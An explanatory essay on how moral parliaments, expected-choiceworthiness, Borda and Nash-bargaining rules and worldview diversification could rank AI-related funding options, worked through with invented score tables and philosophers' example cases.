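# Moral parliaments, worldview diversification and cross-cause models for ranking AI interventions

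## What do these tools compare, and why are they needed?

Moral parliaments, worldview diversification and cross-cause cost-effectiveness models are methods for dividing money or effort among projects without knowing which moral view is correct. In a moral parliament, imaginary delegates for rival moral views vote or bargain over what to do. Worldview diversification means putting substantial resources behind each of several plausible views. A cross-cause model converts estimates of what projects in different fields achieve into one score per project under each moral view.

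Funders can use such methods to weigh, say, malaria nets against better conditions for farmed chickens. Work on artificial intelligence (AI) involves the same kind of choice within a single field. Some projects are meant to keep humanity from going extinct, some to prevent suffering on an enormous scale, and some to protect AI systems that may be sentient. A funder who finds all these aims plausible has only one budget, and a project that serves one aim may do nothing for another or even set it back.

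### Not knowing the facts and not knowing what matters

Alice has £20 to spend on either a restaurant meal or four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) use her case in *Moral Uncertainty* to show that a person can know everything the nets would do and still not know how much she owes to distant strangers. This is moral uncertainty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* defines as uncertainty about fundamental moral principles rather than about morally relevant facts.

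*Normative Uncertainty* (MacAskill, 2014) compares the two kinds of uncertainty through a pair of cases. In the first, a doctor, Susan, has a patient with one of two conditions, each equally likely. One drug cures the first condition completely but kills a patient who has the second. Another drug does the reverse. A third gives a result worth 99 out of 100 whichever condition the patient has, and Susan would be reckless not to choose it. In the second case, she knows all the medical facts. She has one vial of medicine, a human patient and two sick chimpanzees, and she thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare has no moral value and that it counts as much as human welfare. If it has no value, giving the human the whole vial is worth 100 and splitting it is worth 99. If it counts fully, giving the chimpanzees the whole vial is worth 200 and splitting it is worth 199. Splitting the vial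 looks like the sensible choice, as the third drug did in the first case, but here no medical test could resolve Susan's uncertainty.

Further thought might help her. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) proves that, under quite general conditions, pausing to refine one's values has positive expected utility, much as free evidence about the world does. But moral philosophy is slow, and grant decisions have deadlines.

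MacAskill and his co-authors argue against simply acting on the view that seems best, because ethics is hard, thoughtful people disagree about it, and people are generally overconfident. In the psychological studies they cite, subjects who claimed to be 98% certain were wrong about 30% of the time. Those studies tested factual questions with checkable answers, so extending the result to ethics is an inference, though a reasonable one. Some philosophers reject the whole idea of taking moral uncertainty into account. Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman, whose arguments the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys, hold that what a person ought to do depends on the moral truth and not on her beliefs about it. Harman argues that otherwise ignorance of basic morality would be an excuse. That may be right about blame, but it doesn't help funders decide what to do, since they have access to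 the moral truth only through their own uncertain beliefs.

### The working vocabulary

A credence is a degree of confidence between 0 and 1, and a person's credences across rival views sum to 1. Choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing an option on a given view. Some views only rank options by choiceworthiness (lying is worse than not lying), while others also specify how much better one option is than another.

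The essay *Making decisions under moral uncertainty* gives the example of Devon, who is choosing between a fish curry and a tofu curry. He has 25% credence in a view on which a unit of human pleasure counts ten times as much as a unit of fish pleasure, and 75% credence in a view on which fish count for nothing. The fish curry causes 1,000 units of fish suffering and gives Devon 10 units of enjoyment, so its choiceworthiness is −90 on the first view and 10 on the second. The tofu curry scores 5 on both. The stakes are the differences between the two curries' scores on each view: the fish curry scores 5 higher on the view Devon thinks likelier and 95 lower on the other. If he follows the likelier view, he chooses the fish curry, but if he averages the scores weighted by credence, he chooses the tofu.

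The two views differ only in the moral weight of fish, meaning how much a unit of a fish's welfare counts relative to a human's. *Methodology*, which documents the cross-cause model of the American research charity Rethink Priorities, separates moral weight from the probability that a being matters at all. Helping a chicken that has a 50% chance of feeling pain may achieve nothing, while helping one that certainly feels pain, but half as much as a human, does not carry that risk. Someone who dislikes risk will treat the two cases differently even though the average benefit is the same. The distinction applies directly to AI systems, because it is uncertain whether they can feel anything.

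Moral weights, attitudes to risk and some factual beliefs tend to be correlated. A worldview is a set of these that is complete enough to determine a score for every option.

A funder needs to score projects by their marginal value, which is what a bit more money would add. This may be far below what a project has achieved per dollar on average. As Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund* explains, money tends to go to a fund's best opportunities first, so each further dollar tends to do somewhat less than the one before. The funder Open Philanthropy gave these diminishing returns as one reason for not putting everything behind a single cause.

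Better data on costs and results would not settle such choices. According to Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions*, beliefs about animals' moral weight, attitudes to risk and views on whether anyone can foresee long-run effects matter at least as much as cost-effectiveness in deciding where the money should go. When it announced its fund, Rethink Priorities argued that backing only one cause requires extremely high confidence in one's answers to these questions. The charity has an interest in that conclusion because its fund spreads donations across causes, but this does not make the argument any weaker.

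### Four kinds of future

Work on AI matters largely because it affects which broad kind of future comes about. Four of these outcome classes recur in the debate: human extinction, survival with good lives, survival with vast suffering, and futures in which digital minds make up much or most of the population. A digital mind is an AI system or other computation that has, or might have, experiences that matter morally. The last class overlaps with the others, since digital minds could live well or badly and could exist with or without humans.

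For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters about digital minds, using a narrower definition that requires a real capacity for subjective experience. The median estimates were a 90% chance that such minds are possible, a 20% chance that they exist by 2030, and a 50% chance that they exist by 2050. If the first one arrives by 2040, the median forecast is that their combined capacity for welfare will match that of a billion humans within five years. Respondents disagreed on whether that welfare would be positive or negative on balance, though they leaned slightly towards positive. As Caviola and Saad acknowledge, the sample probably contains too many people who already thought the subject important, so the figures are better evidence for including digital minds in the comparison than for any particular date. The research agenda *Digital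 Minds* adds that digital suffering could quickly far exceed the suffering that exists now.

A pandemic that killed everyone would leave no one to settle other planets, but an AI system that displaced humanity might itself spread through space. *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* warns that such a system might create sentient minds because they were useful for its goals, whether or not they suffered. The essay also describes a future with an astronomically large population in which 99% of individuals live very well and 1% suffer greatly. This example shows what goes wrong when a funder gives each project a single score for "reducing AI risk".

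To make the arithmetic easy, suppose that this future holds 100 billion people and that a funder is considering two grants. The first grant moves one percentage point of probability from extinction to this future. The second moves one percentage point from this future to a version in which the unlucky 1% also live well, without changing the chance of extinction. Both grants make a bad outcome of AI one percentage point less likely, so they tie on a single risk score.

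If each good life counts as +1 and each miserable life as −1, the flawed future is worth 99 billion minus 1 billion, or 98 billion, so the first grant has an expected value of 980 million. The second turns a billion miserable lives into good ones, a gain of 2 billion, and one per cent of that is 20 million. The grants no longer tie, because the first is now 49 times better. But for someone who counts only the miserable lives, the first grant does harm, since it adds 10 million of them in expectation, while the second removes 10 million.

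### No common unit

Scoring each option separately under each worldview shows where the worldviews disagree, but not how to combine the scores. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with a person who can save five people by killing one, and who divides her credence evenly between utilitarianism and a theory that absolutely forbids killing the innocent. To weigh the two theories, she must know whether a net loss of four lives is worse under utilitarianism than a forbidden killing is under the other theory, and she can't learn this from either one.

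MacAskill and colleagues explain that within one theory, the size of a difference in choiceworthiness can have a clear meaning. The gap between A and B equals the gap between B and C if getting B for certain is exactly as good as a fifty-fifty chance of A or C. But this leaves the scale and zero point open. If CW is a correct list of choiceworthiness scores, so is k × CW + c, for any positive k and any c. Multiplying a utilitarian's scores by a million changes no utilitarian judgement, but it can change the ranking when those scores are averaged with another theory's.

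Treating one unit on each view's scale as equal seems natural, but it can make matters worse. In a case the same book discusses, the philosopher Brian Hedden does this with the view that total happiness matters and the view that average happiness matters. Suppose a policy would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness, from 1 unit to 0.5. Total happiness would rise by 6 billion units, from 6 billion to 12 billion, so the gain on the first view would be 12 billion times the loss on the second. Someone who averages across the two views must favour the policy unless she is more than 99.99999999% sure that the average is what counts.

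Hedden and other sceptics conclude that such comparisons are meaningless, or nearly always so. MacAskill and his co-authors think this goes too far. Two utilitarians who differ only over whether animals count can surely agree on the value of saving a human life, and that shared value can serve as a unit of comparison. They think the same holds for a utilitarian who counts only people alive now and one who counts everyone who will ever live. This seems right, but it makes the stakes orders of magnitude larger for the second utilitarian in any decision that bears on extinction, because she also counts trillions of possible descendants. And often two theories share no such value, as with a utilitarian and a Kantian.

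Other proposals impose a scale that doesn't come from the theories themselves. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed treating the gap between the best and worst available options as the same size for every theory, so that no theory gains influence merely because its numbers are large. But the exchange rate between two theories then changes with the list of options, which can lead to a series of choices that every theory considered rates as worse than an available alternative. A later proposal equalises the variance of each theory's scores over all possible options, not just the available ones. This requires weighting an infinite set of options, and nobody has found a way to do so that is clearly not arbitrary, so someone has to choose one, and that choice can matter as much as the credences.

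### An invented example

This example and its numbers are invented. A funder has four options. Alignment research (A) is technical work to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. A pause campaign (P) tries to slow AI development. Digital-minds welfare work (W) studies which AI systems might have experiences that matter and how to treat them. Work against worst-case suffering (S) tries to make the worst futures less likely. The funder divides her confidence among four worldviews and scores each option from 0 to 10 under each worldview.

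| Worldview | Credence | A | P | W | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total longtermist | 40% | 10 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Suffering-focused | 25% | 0 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| Digital-minds-inclusive | 20% | 0 | 6 | 10 | 5 |
| Present-people | 15% | 10 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

A total longtermist wants the sum of welfare over the whole future to be as large as possible, so she might put survival first and not mind delay much. Real longtermists vary. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, describes a marked shift among them towards AI risks other than extinction, and those who have made it could well score W and S higher.

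On a suffering-focused view, preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness. Someone with this view might give alignment a 0 because human survival could lead to futures with a great deal of misery, and because an AI system that almost shares human values (a "near miss") could go wrong in worse ways than one with random goals. The 0 in this example is harsher than the rating in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, which is written from a suffering-focused view. That paper rates alignment work as roughly neutral or slightly positive when the people doing it pay little attention to near misses, and as strongly positive when they take great care to avoid them.

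Someone who gives digital minds full moral weight might welcome a slowdown as time to prepare, and might rate alignment lower because monitoring AI systems and shutting them off could harm them. Some of Caviola and Saad's respondents expected safety and welfare to conflict, while others thought that well-aligned systems would need less coercive control.

The present-people view counts only people alive now, who stand to gain from advanced AI and may die waiting for it. In a simple model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) supposes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and 1,400 years with it. Launching at once raises life expectancy if the probability x that it kills everyone is below about 97%, because (1 − x) × 1,400 is then greater than 40. When he lets safety improve over time, a delay of a few years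 is often worth it if the initial risk is high. That fits a high score for alignment and a middling one for slowing down, though someone with this view who feared a much longer delay would score slowing down lower. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports one proposal for a long delay, from the nonprofit AI Futures Project, which would put superintelligence off until 2040.

The table also addresses the problem of units by scoring every row from 0 to 10. The best and worst of the four options are therefore equally far apart on every worldview, which is Lockhart's rule. A 0 marks the option a worldview favours least, which need not be useless or harmful. The total longtermist could object that her row should read 10,000, 7,000, 2,000 and 0 because the whole future is at stake. The rule also makes her scores depend on which options are included. If we added a fifth option that she considers twice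 as good as alignment research and rescaled her row to run from 0 to 10, the original four scores would become 5, 3.5, 1 and 0, although she had not changed her mind about any of those options.

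## How does a moral parliament reach a decision?

A funder needs a rule for turning a table of scores into a choice. This rule, called an aggregation method, can change which option wins. In the invented example, alignment research wins under some rules and the pause campaign wins under others. A moral parliament is a family of such rules, because its decision depends on how the delegates vote and what deals they are allowed to make beforehand.

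### From a metaphor to a voting procedure

In a moral parliament, each moral theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain for one another's support and then vote. Nick Bostrom proposed the idea in 2006 and developed it with Toby Ord. An early sketch appeared in his blog post *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?* (Bostrom, 2009). Bostrom offered the parliament as a metaphor that seemed roughly right, and acknowledged that it left much open.

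His example is a person with 90% credence in egoism, the view that she should serve only her own interests, and 10% in total utilitarianism. The egoist delegates mostly get their way, but the utilitarian delegates can trade their influence on matters they think minor for support on the few they think most important. The person might end up giving part of her income to research on existential risks and otherwise living selfishly.

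Under an ordinary majority vote, egoists with 90 seats out of 100 would have no reason to bargain with anyone. Bostrom and Ord therefore have the delegates believe that a lottery will decide the matter, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops this idea into a fuller proposal and calls such a lottery proportional chances voting. Because every vote would shift the odds, even a large majority gains by winning over a small minority, which it can do by finding an option that both sides like almost as much as their own favourite. In fact, the option with the most votes wins, which avoids the risk of a lottery picking something almost nobody supports. Real politicians would soon notice the deception, but these delegates are imaginary, so we can stipulate that they don't.

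Suppose the funder's parliament has 100 seats: 40 for total longtermists, 25 for the suffering-focused view, 20 for the digital-minds-inclusive view and 15 for the present-people view. Without deals, each delegate votes for the option with the highest score in their row. Alignment research (A) gets 55% of the votes, work against worst-case suffering (S) 25%, digital-minds welfare work (W) 20%, and the pause campaign (P) none. In a lottery weighted by vote share, the longtermists' expected score is 0.55 × 10 + 0.20 × 2 = 5.9, and the suffering-focused delegates' is 0.25 × 10 + 0.20 × 6 = 3.7.

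These two groups can both do better by voting for P, which they score at 7 and 5. P then has a 65% chance, W 20% and A 15%. The longtermists' expected score rises to 6.45 and the suffering-focused delegates' to 4.45. No other pair of groups could both gain by moving all their votes to one option. The digital-minds delegates' expected score also rises, from 3.25 to 5.9, although they aren't part of the deal, while the present-people delegates' score falls from 5.75 to 4.1. When the votes are counted, P wins.

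If the delegates had known that the option with the most votes would win, the longtermists and the present-people delegates would have had 55 votes for A between them and no reason to negotiate with anyone else. The result here therefore depends on the imaginary lottery. It also depends on an assumption about which deal the delegates reach, and Newberry and Ord give no theory of how to predict that deal. In their test case, Kira is choosing dinner. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, 30% that vertebrates count too, 10% that all animals count, including clams, and 20% in a flat prohibition on pork. She would enjoy the pork pie most, then the linguine with clams, then the lentil curry. Sixty delegates firmly oppose the pie and ten firmly oppose the clams. Few delegates rank the curry first, but none strongly objects to it. Newberry and Ord judge that the parliament would most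 plausibly settle on the curry, though they grant that the case has too little structure for a formal verdict.

### Rules that only count

Other aggregation methods do not use bargaining. In the table below, pᵢ is the credence in worldview i, and CWᵢ(a) is option a's choiceworthiness score under that worldview. Each rule picks the option with the highest number in its row.

| Rule | What it maximises | A | P | W | S |
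|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite theory | CW(a) on the likeliest worldview | 10 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Favourite option | total pᵢ of worldviews that rank a first | 55% | 0% | 20% | 25% |
| Approval voting | total pᵢ of worldviews with CWᵢ(a) ≥ 5 | 55% | 85% | 45% | 45% |
| MEC | Σ pᵢ × CWᵢ(a) | 5.5 | 5.85 | 4.3 | 3.65 |
| Borda | Σ pᵢ × (number of options i ranks below a) | 1.65 | 1.75 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

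Following the favourite theory is the easiest of these rules to apply, and it doesn't require comparing one theory's units with another's. Its weakness is that the result depends on how the funder counts theories. If she notices that total longtermism comes in two versions, gives each 20%, and finds that both score the four options identically, the suffering-focused view becomes her favourite at 25%. She must then fund S, which has the lowest expected score, even though she has learned nothing relevant to the choice.

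The philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend the rule, propose counting two theories as one if the decision-maker is certain they will never recommend different actions. MacAskill and colleagues reply that, on this count, a real person's confidence is spread over a huge number of slightly different theories. The person might have 2% credence in their favourite theory and 1% in each of ninety-eight others, all of which recommend against the action it favours.

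Choosing the option most likely to be right avoids this problem, since splitting a theory in two leaves the total credence behind each option unchanged. This rule also picks A in the example. But it counts only first places, so P gets no credit for ranking second on three worldviews and third on the fourth. The two rules disagree in Kira's case. Her favourite theory recommends the pie, but the linguine is permissible on views with a combined credence of 50%, more than any other dish.

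Approval voting takes some account of second-best options, but someone has to set the approval threshold. If worldviews approve of every option they score at 5 or more, the pause campaign (P) wins easily. If the threshold is 7, P drops to 40% and A wins with 55%. Newberry and Ord treat the favourite-option rule as a version of approval voting in which delegates approve whatever their theory permits and may not make deals.

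Maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) uses the scores themselves. For P the sum is 0.40 × 7 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.20 × 6 + 0.15 × 4 = 5.85. MEC has had more support from philosophers than any rival, largely because it treats moral uncertainty as expected utility theory treats uncertainty about facts. MacAskill and colleagues defend assigning probabilities to moral truths against the objection that these truths, unlike the weather, could not have been otherwise. They give the example of the thousandth decimal digit of π, whose value is fixed by necessity. Someone who hasn't worked it out should still be willing to pay 10 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the digit is 7.

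Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, think the analogy is weaker than this because rival moral theories have no agreed common unit. They also doubt that a morally uncertain person should look for the best gamble rather than the best compromise.

### Theories that only rank

The expected value that MEC uses is undefined if any of the theories only ranks options, without assigning them numbers. According to MacAskill and colleagues, Kant's ethics is plausibly such a theory. In it, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it makes no sense to ask which difference is larger.

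The Borda rule, which MacAskill and colleagues recommend for such cases, needs only each theory's ranking of the options. In their example, a judge believes that a murder defendant is innocent and knows that a crowd will riot if she acquits him. She can convict, call a retrial or acquit. She has 35% credence in a theory that ranks the options in that order, 34% in one that ranks the retrial first, then acquittal, then conviction, and 31% in one that ranks acquittal first, then the retrial, then conviction. Under both favourite rules, she should convict a man she believes is innocent. The Borda rule selects the retrial. With 2, 1 and 0 points for first, second and third place, weighted by credence in percentage points, the retrial scores 134, acquittal 96 and conviction 70.

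In the funder's example, Borda ranks P above A, even though A beats each of the other three options by 55 to 45 in a head-to-head comparison. Many voting theorists hold that an option which beats every other should win. P loses to A by 10 points but beats W by 10 and S by 50. Borda adds these margins, which gives P a total of 50 and A a total of 30. MacAskill and colleagues favor Borda because, under any method that always elects the head-to-head winner, becoming more confident in a theory can lead to a choice that is worse according to that theory. This can't happen under Borda, and it would be a serious defect in a tool for people whose moral views are still developing.

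The drawback is that Borda discards any numbers a theory has. The suffering-focused view scores P, W and S at 5, 6 and 10, but Borda treats the one-point step from P to W as equal to the four-point step from W to S. A funder with some worldviews that give numbers and others that only rank must either discard information or find a way to combine the two kinds. Tarsney, in *Vive la Différence?*, considers three ways to handle the mix: add numerical structure to the theories that lack it, remove it from those that have it, or combine similar theories first and then combine the results. He defends the last as the least bad. He also points out that theories differ in more than whether they give numbers or rankings. Some only sort acts into permitted and forbidden, and common-sense morality seems to be precise on some questions and vague on others.

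### Where the stakes come from

Under MEC, P leads A by only 0.35 points, and the lead depends on the scale. Scoring every row from 0 to 10 follows Lockhart's rule, also known as normalisation by range, which replaces each score with

(CWᵢ(a) − lowest score in row i) ÷ (highest score in row i − lowest score in row i)

and then, in this case, multiplies by 10. Normalisation by variance divides each row by its standard deviation, which measures how far the scores typically lie from the row's average. Newberry and Ord cite a 2020 paper by Owen Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord that found variance the most promising approach.

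Over the four available options, the standard deviations are 3.96 for the total longtermist row, 3.56 for the suffering-focused and digital-minds rows, and 3.90 for the present-people row. If 0 still marks each view's least favoured option, the expected scores become 1.39 for A, 1.55 for P, 1.18 for W and 1.02 for S. The order is unchanged, but P's lead widens slightly because the suffering-focused and digital-minds views gain about 11% in influence relative to total longtermism.

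Both procedures aim to give every view an equal say, but one objection is that they rely on an unstated assumption about how much each view has at stake. Suppose the differences in the total longtermist's row really matter 1.3 times as much as those in the other three rows. The longtermist's scores of 10 and 7 become 13 and 9.1, and the expected scores become 6.7 for A and 6.69 for P. If a funder announced that her model favoured a pause, that result would depend partly on the assumption that the four views have equally much at stake, and she has no evidence that the right multiplier is 1 rather than 1.3.

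Kira's dinner makes the assumption look odd. The choice affects only how much she enjoys one meal on the human-centred view, but on two of the others it affects the suffering and slaughter of animals. Normalising by range over the three dishes makes these differences equally large. Normalising over a wider set of decisions would probably restore the contrast, since dinner would then take up a small part of the human-centred view's scale, but the choice of which decisions to include would be arbitrary.

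### When one view swamps the rest

Leaving the stakes unequal creates a different problem. If the total longtermist's row is 10,000, 7,000, 2,000 and 0, as she might well insist, MEC picks A by a wide margin. It would still pick A if the funder had only 0.1% credence in total longtermism and divided the rest among the other three views in their present proportions. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. The decision-maker ends up following a theory she thinks is almost certainly false because its stakes are so large.

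*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) describes Heiyau, who is nearly sure that insects feel nothing. She reads that about 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any one time, 11 to 12 orders of magnitude more than there are humans. Her credence that insects are sentient is tiny but well above 10⁻¹¹, so she devotes almost all her time and money to a project she believes is completely worthless.

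Greaves and Cotton-Barratt are unsure whether this is a mistake. They note that a person who is nearly certain of consequentialism might reasonably refuse to kill one person for a modest benefit to others, because of a lingering doubt about whether killing is forbidden. It is hard to endorse that refusal and condemn Heiyau without saying how small a credence is too small to act on. Avoiding fanaticism also creates problems. Newberry and Ord cite the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who showed that every approach to uncertainty about facts is reckless in this way, is too timid (it may refuse to let even enormous gains outweigh a slight drop in the chance of getting them), or makes inconsistent choices from one decision to the next.

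The parliament avoids fanaticism because each theory's number of seats depends only on the credence assigned to it. A theory on which every decision is momentous gets no extra delegates, and its delegates can only choose where to use the influence they have. Newberry and Ord accept that the drawback is inconsistency across choices. Suppose three theories each hold a third of the seats and rank three options as A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B respectively. Two thirds of the delegates then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A parliament that makes such decisions one at a time can end up with a series of choices that is worse, according to every theory, than another available series. A single vote on all of life's decisions would remove the problem, but nobody could work out the result.

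Newberry and Ord also argue that the parliament is better than MEC at finding compromises. A case from Kaczmarek and colleagues illustrates the difference. Ten giraffes are trapped in one mine shaft and twenty canaries in another, and water is rising. Blocking a shaft saves the animals in it and drowns the others. If the decision-maker blocks neither, some of each survive. The decision-maker is evenly divided between the view that a canary's life counts as much as a giraffe's and the view that it counts a quarter as much.

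| | Equal status | Canary counts ¼ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the giraffes | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Save the canaries | 20 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Block neither shaft | 16 | 8 | 12 |

MEC narrowly favours the canaries. A coin toss between the delegates' two favourite options would have an expected value of 15 on the first view and 7.5 on the second, so delegates for both views would rather agree to block neither shaft.

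However, the delegates accept a compromise only if they prefer it to the lottery. Newberry and Ord draw a diagram of two options, each excellent on one theory and barely tolerable on the other, and suggest that a parliament could choose an option in between even where MEC never would. Suppose each of the two options scores 10 on one theory and 0 on the other, while the compromise scores 4 on both. With equal credences, each side can expect 5 from the lottery, so it would refuse the compromise unless its delegates disliked risk. Newberry and Ord do not say whether the delegates do.

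### Bargaining by formula

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt set out to make the parliamentary idea precise by dropping the voting and keeping the bargaining. They use a solution from the mathematician John Nash, weighted by credence. It picks the option a that maximises

Π (CWᵢ(a) − CWᵢ(d))^pᵢ

where Π means that the terms for all the worldviews are multiplied together. The letter d stands for the disagreement point, which is what happens if the talks fail. Each bracket is therefore a worldview's gain over having no deal, and a higher credence makes that gain count for more. No worldview may end up below its disagreement point.

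Suppose d gives each worldview the score of its least favoured option, which is 0 in every row of the funder's table. A then has a product of 0, because it scores 0 for the suffering-focused and digital-minds views. W and S also have products of 0, since each is the least favoured option of some worldview. P wins with a product of 7^0.40 × 5^0.25 × 6^0.20 × 4^0.15, or about 5.7. It also beats every lottery that mixes the four options.

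Multiplying the total longtermist's row by 1,000 raises every option's product by the same factor (1,000^0.40, or about 16), so P still wins. Kaczmarek and colleagues regard this as a major advantage of bargaining, since it doesn't require comparing units across theories and inflating a theory's stakes can't make it win. The method still needs numbers within each theory, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say they don't know how to extend it to theories that lack them. It is therefore no better than MEC at including a view that only ranks options.

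The disagreement point, meaning what happens if bargaining fails, is a more serious difficulty. In a wage negotiation it might be a strike, whose effects on each side can be estimated. But moral theories do not literally negotiate, so there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list several candidates, including the worst available result for each theory, the result of doing nothing, and a lottery that picks one theory to choose for everyone, with each theory's chance equal to its credence.

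In the funder's example, moving from the first of these to the lottery changes the answer. The lottery is worth 5.75 to the present-people view and P is worth only 4, so P is no longer acceptable to that view. No single option leaves all four views at least as well off as the lottery does, so the Nash solution becomes a mixture, with roughly a 47% chance of P, 38% of A and 15% of S. A funder who wants one answer from this method must therefore defend a particular disagreement point, much as a user of MEC must defend a scale.

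The disagreement point can even bring fanaticism back. Suppose a likely theory prefers option a, while an unlikely theory, with 1% credence, prefers b and considers a breakdown exactly as bad as a. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's formula then selects b if, on the likely theory, the loss from going from b to a breakdown is more than 99 times the loss from going from a to b. The unlikely theory gets its preferred option because, on the likely theory, avoiding a breakdown matters far more than getting a instead of b.

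### How bargaining compares with MEC

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt compare the Nash method mainly with a version of MEC that normalises the theories by range or variance. They find that both can ignore an option that every theory considers inferior to some other, as long as one sets the disagreement point, or measures the spread of scores, using only the remaining options. They find Nash bargaining somewhat less prone to fanaticism, though not immune. Their two main criticisms of Nash bargaining concern how it handles risk and how it divides up decisions.

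Maximising the Nash product is equivalent to maximising the credence-weighted average of the logarithms of the gains. Because a logarithm rises more slowly as the gain grows, the method tends to select moderate gains for every theory over large gains for some and small ones for others. Suppose James, a donor, has 60% credence in a theory that favours a poverty charity and 40% in one that favours an animal charity, and that on each theory value is proportional to the money its favoured charity receives. Under MEC, James gives everything to one charity, unless the two tie. Under Nash bargaining, with gains measured from the worst result for each theory, he splits the money 60 to 40, which many people would find attractive.

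But under the Nash method, James could just as well draw lots, giving the poverty charity a 60% chance of getting the whole sum and the animal charity a 40% chance. The two options have the same average result on each theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as content with the draw. If they are right, the method's reason for recommending a split differs from the reason those people want one.

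The criticism about dividing up decisions uses the case of Jenny, who must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a million dollars to homeless people or to reducing extinction risk. She is evenly divided between a total utilitarian theory, which slightly favours killing the one and strongly favours reducing extinction risk, and a common-sense theory, which is strongly against killing and slightly favours helping the homeless. Nash bargaining makes each choice a coin toss if she considers them separately, but considering them together allows a trade in which she lets the two die and funds work on extinction risk, following each theory on the issue where its preference is stronger. Under MEC, she would make the same choices either way, provided that both theories treat the two issues as independent. A foundation using the Nash method could therefore reach a different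 portfolio if its board considers grants one by one than if it votes once a year on the whole programme.

Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the choice between these framings need not be arbitrary, because a person's options are the plans she is able to decide on now. Jenny can decide on both matters at once, so she should treat them together, but nobody can decide now on a complete plan for the rest of her life. The rule is sensible for Jenny, but "able to decide" is vague, and they leave the exact conditions for further work. An annual budget would probably count as one decision under their rule, though it is less clear whether a ten-year strategy would.

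In the 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of MEC, and they still favored MEC in the abstract of a 2023 working paper. In the version published in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy*, they instead call it an open question which is better. The change seems justified, because the objection about framing has at least a partial answer and each method depends on a choice that the moral theories don't settle.

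Kaczmarek and colleagues also propose a disagreement point. Each theory gets a share of the decision-maker's resources equal to her credence in it, and the disagreement point is whatever the theories would do with their shares if they made no trades. Where the options are indivisible, a lottery gives each theory that same chance of deciding. This produces awkward results when no deal is available. Someone with 10% credence that she should push a man in front of a trolley to save two others would have a 10% chance of having to push him. One of the three co-authors finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive", so they also offer a version in which she does whatever is most likely to win the lottery. A funder who can divide her money doesn't need a lottery.

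## How does worldview diversification divide a budget?

A funder can give each worldview a share of the budget instead of a share of the votes. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has worked in roughly this way for a decade. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky, in *Worldview Diversification* (2016), described the policy as putting significant resources behind each worldview that the organisation finds highly plausible. He did not specify how large each share should be. One option is proportional budgets, where each worldview's share equals the funder's credence in it.

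### Karnofsky's case

Karnofsky starts with the argument for backing only one worldview. By the estimates he used, the Against Malaria Foundation could prevent the loss of a year of human life for about $100, while a dollar spent persuading companies to stop caging hens spared more than 200 hens from cages. If each hen gets two years that are 25% better, the dollar buys the equivalent of 100 hen-years. If a hen's year counts as much as a human's, the hen campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar. They still do 100 times as much if a human year counts for 100 hen-years, but they do no good if hens don't matter. The two causes are close in value only for a narrow range of moral weights, so one is probably far better. A funder who wants to do the most good on average, and doesn't mind the risk of achieving nothing, seems to have reason to put her whole budget behind her best guess.

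Karnofsky's answer depends on deep uncertainty about which worldview is right and on diminishing returns to funding. He could imagine deciding that any of several worldviews was the best guide to giving, partly because intelligent people who know the arguments for each one still reject it. He also thought that in a field such as farm animal welfare or AI risk, a funder giving much more than tens of millions of dollars a year would run short of good projects. He guessed that ten times the money would do only about twice the good.

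Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a first tranche of money does 5 units of good on the best of them and 1 unit on each of the others. Suppose also that ten tranches on one worldview do only twice as much good as the first tranche alone. Spreading ten tranches evenly then does 5 + 9 = 14 units of good, while putting all ten behind the best worldview does 2 × 5 = 10. Karnofsky adds that the estimates might contain large mistakes. If a first tranche on one unidentified worldview would really do 1,000 units of good, an even spread is certain to include that worldview. A funder who backs a single worldview has perhaps a 10% chance of picking it and getting 2,000 units, for an average of 200.

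This argument fails when funding one worldview does far more good than funding the others, as Karnofsky acknowledges. If the best one yields k units per tranche, spreading yields 9 + k and concentrating yields 2k, so concentrating is better once k exceeds 9. For the hen campaigns, k is far above 9 on any view that gives hens much weight. Karnofsky distrusts multiples of that size because he is also uncertain about the method of calculating expected value itself, and he tends to treat the plausible worldviews as roughly comparable. Someone who trusts the multiples more than he does has little reason to accept this argument.

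Karnofsky's other main argument doesn't depend on a common scale. In it, people with different values must agree how to use resources from behind a veil of ignorance, before they learn how much each of them will have. They might agree that anyone who ends up vastly richer than the rest will fund everyone's most important causes, up to the point of diminishing returns. If ten times the money does only twice the good, the rich person gives up at most half of what she could have achieved by her own values, while the others gain enormously. Karnofsky thinks a funder who is torn between value systems should act as if she had made this agreement. The argument supports diversification better than it supports proportional budgets, because the size of each payment depends on how much money a cause can use well rather than on anyone's credence.

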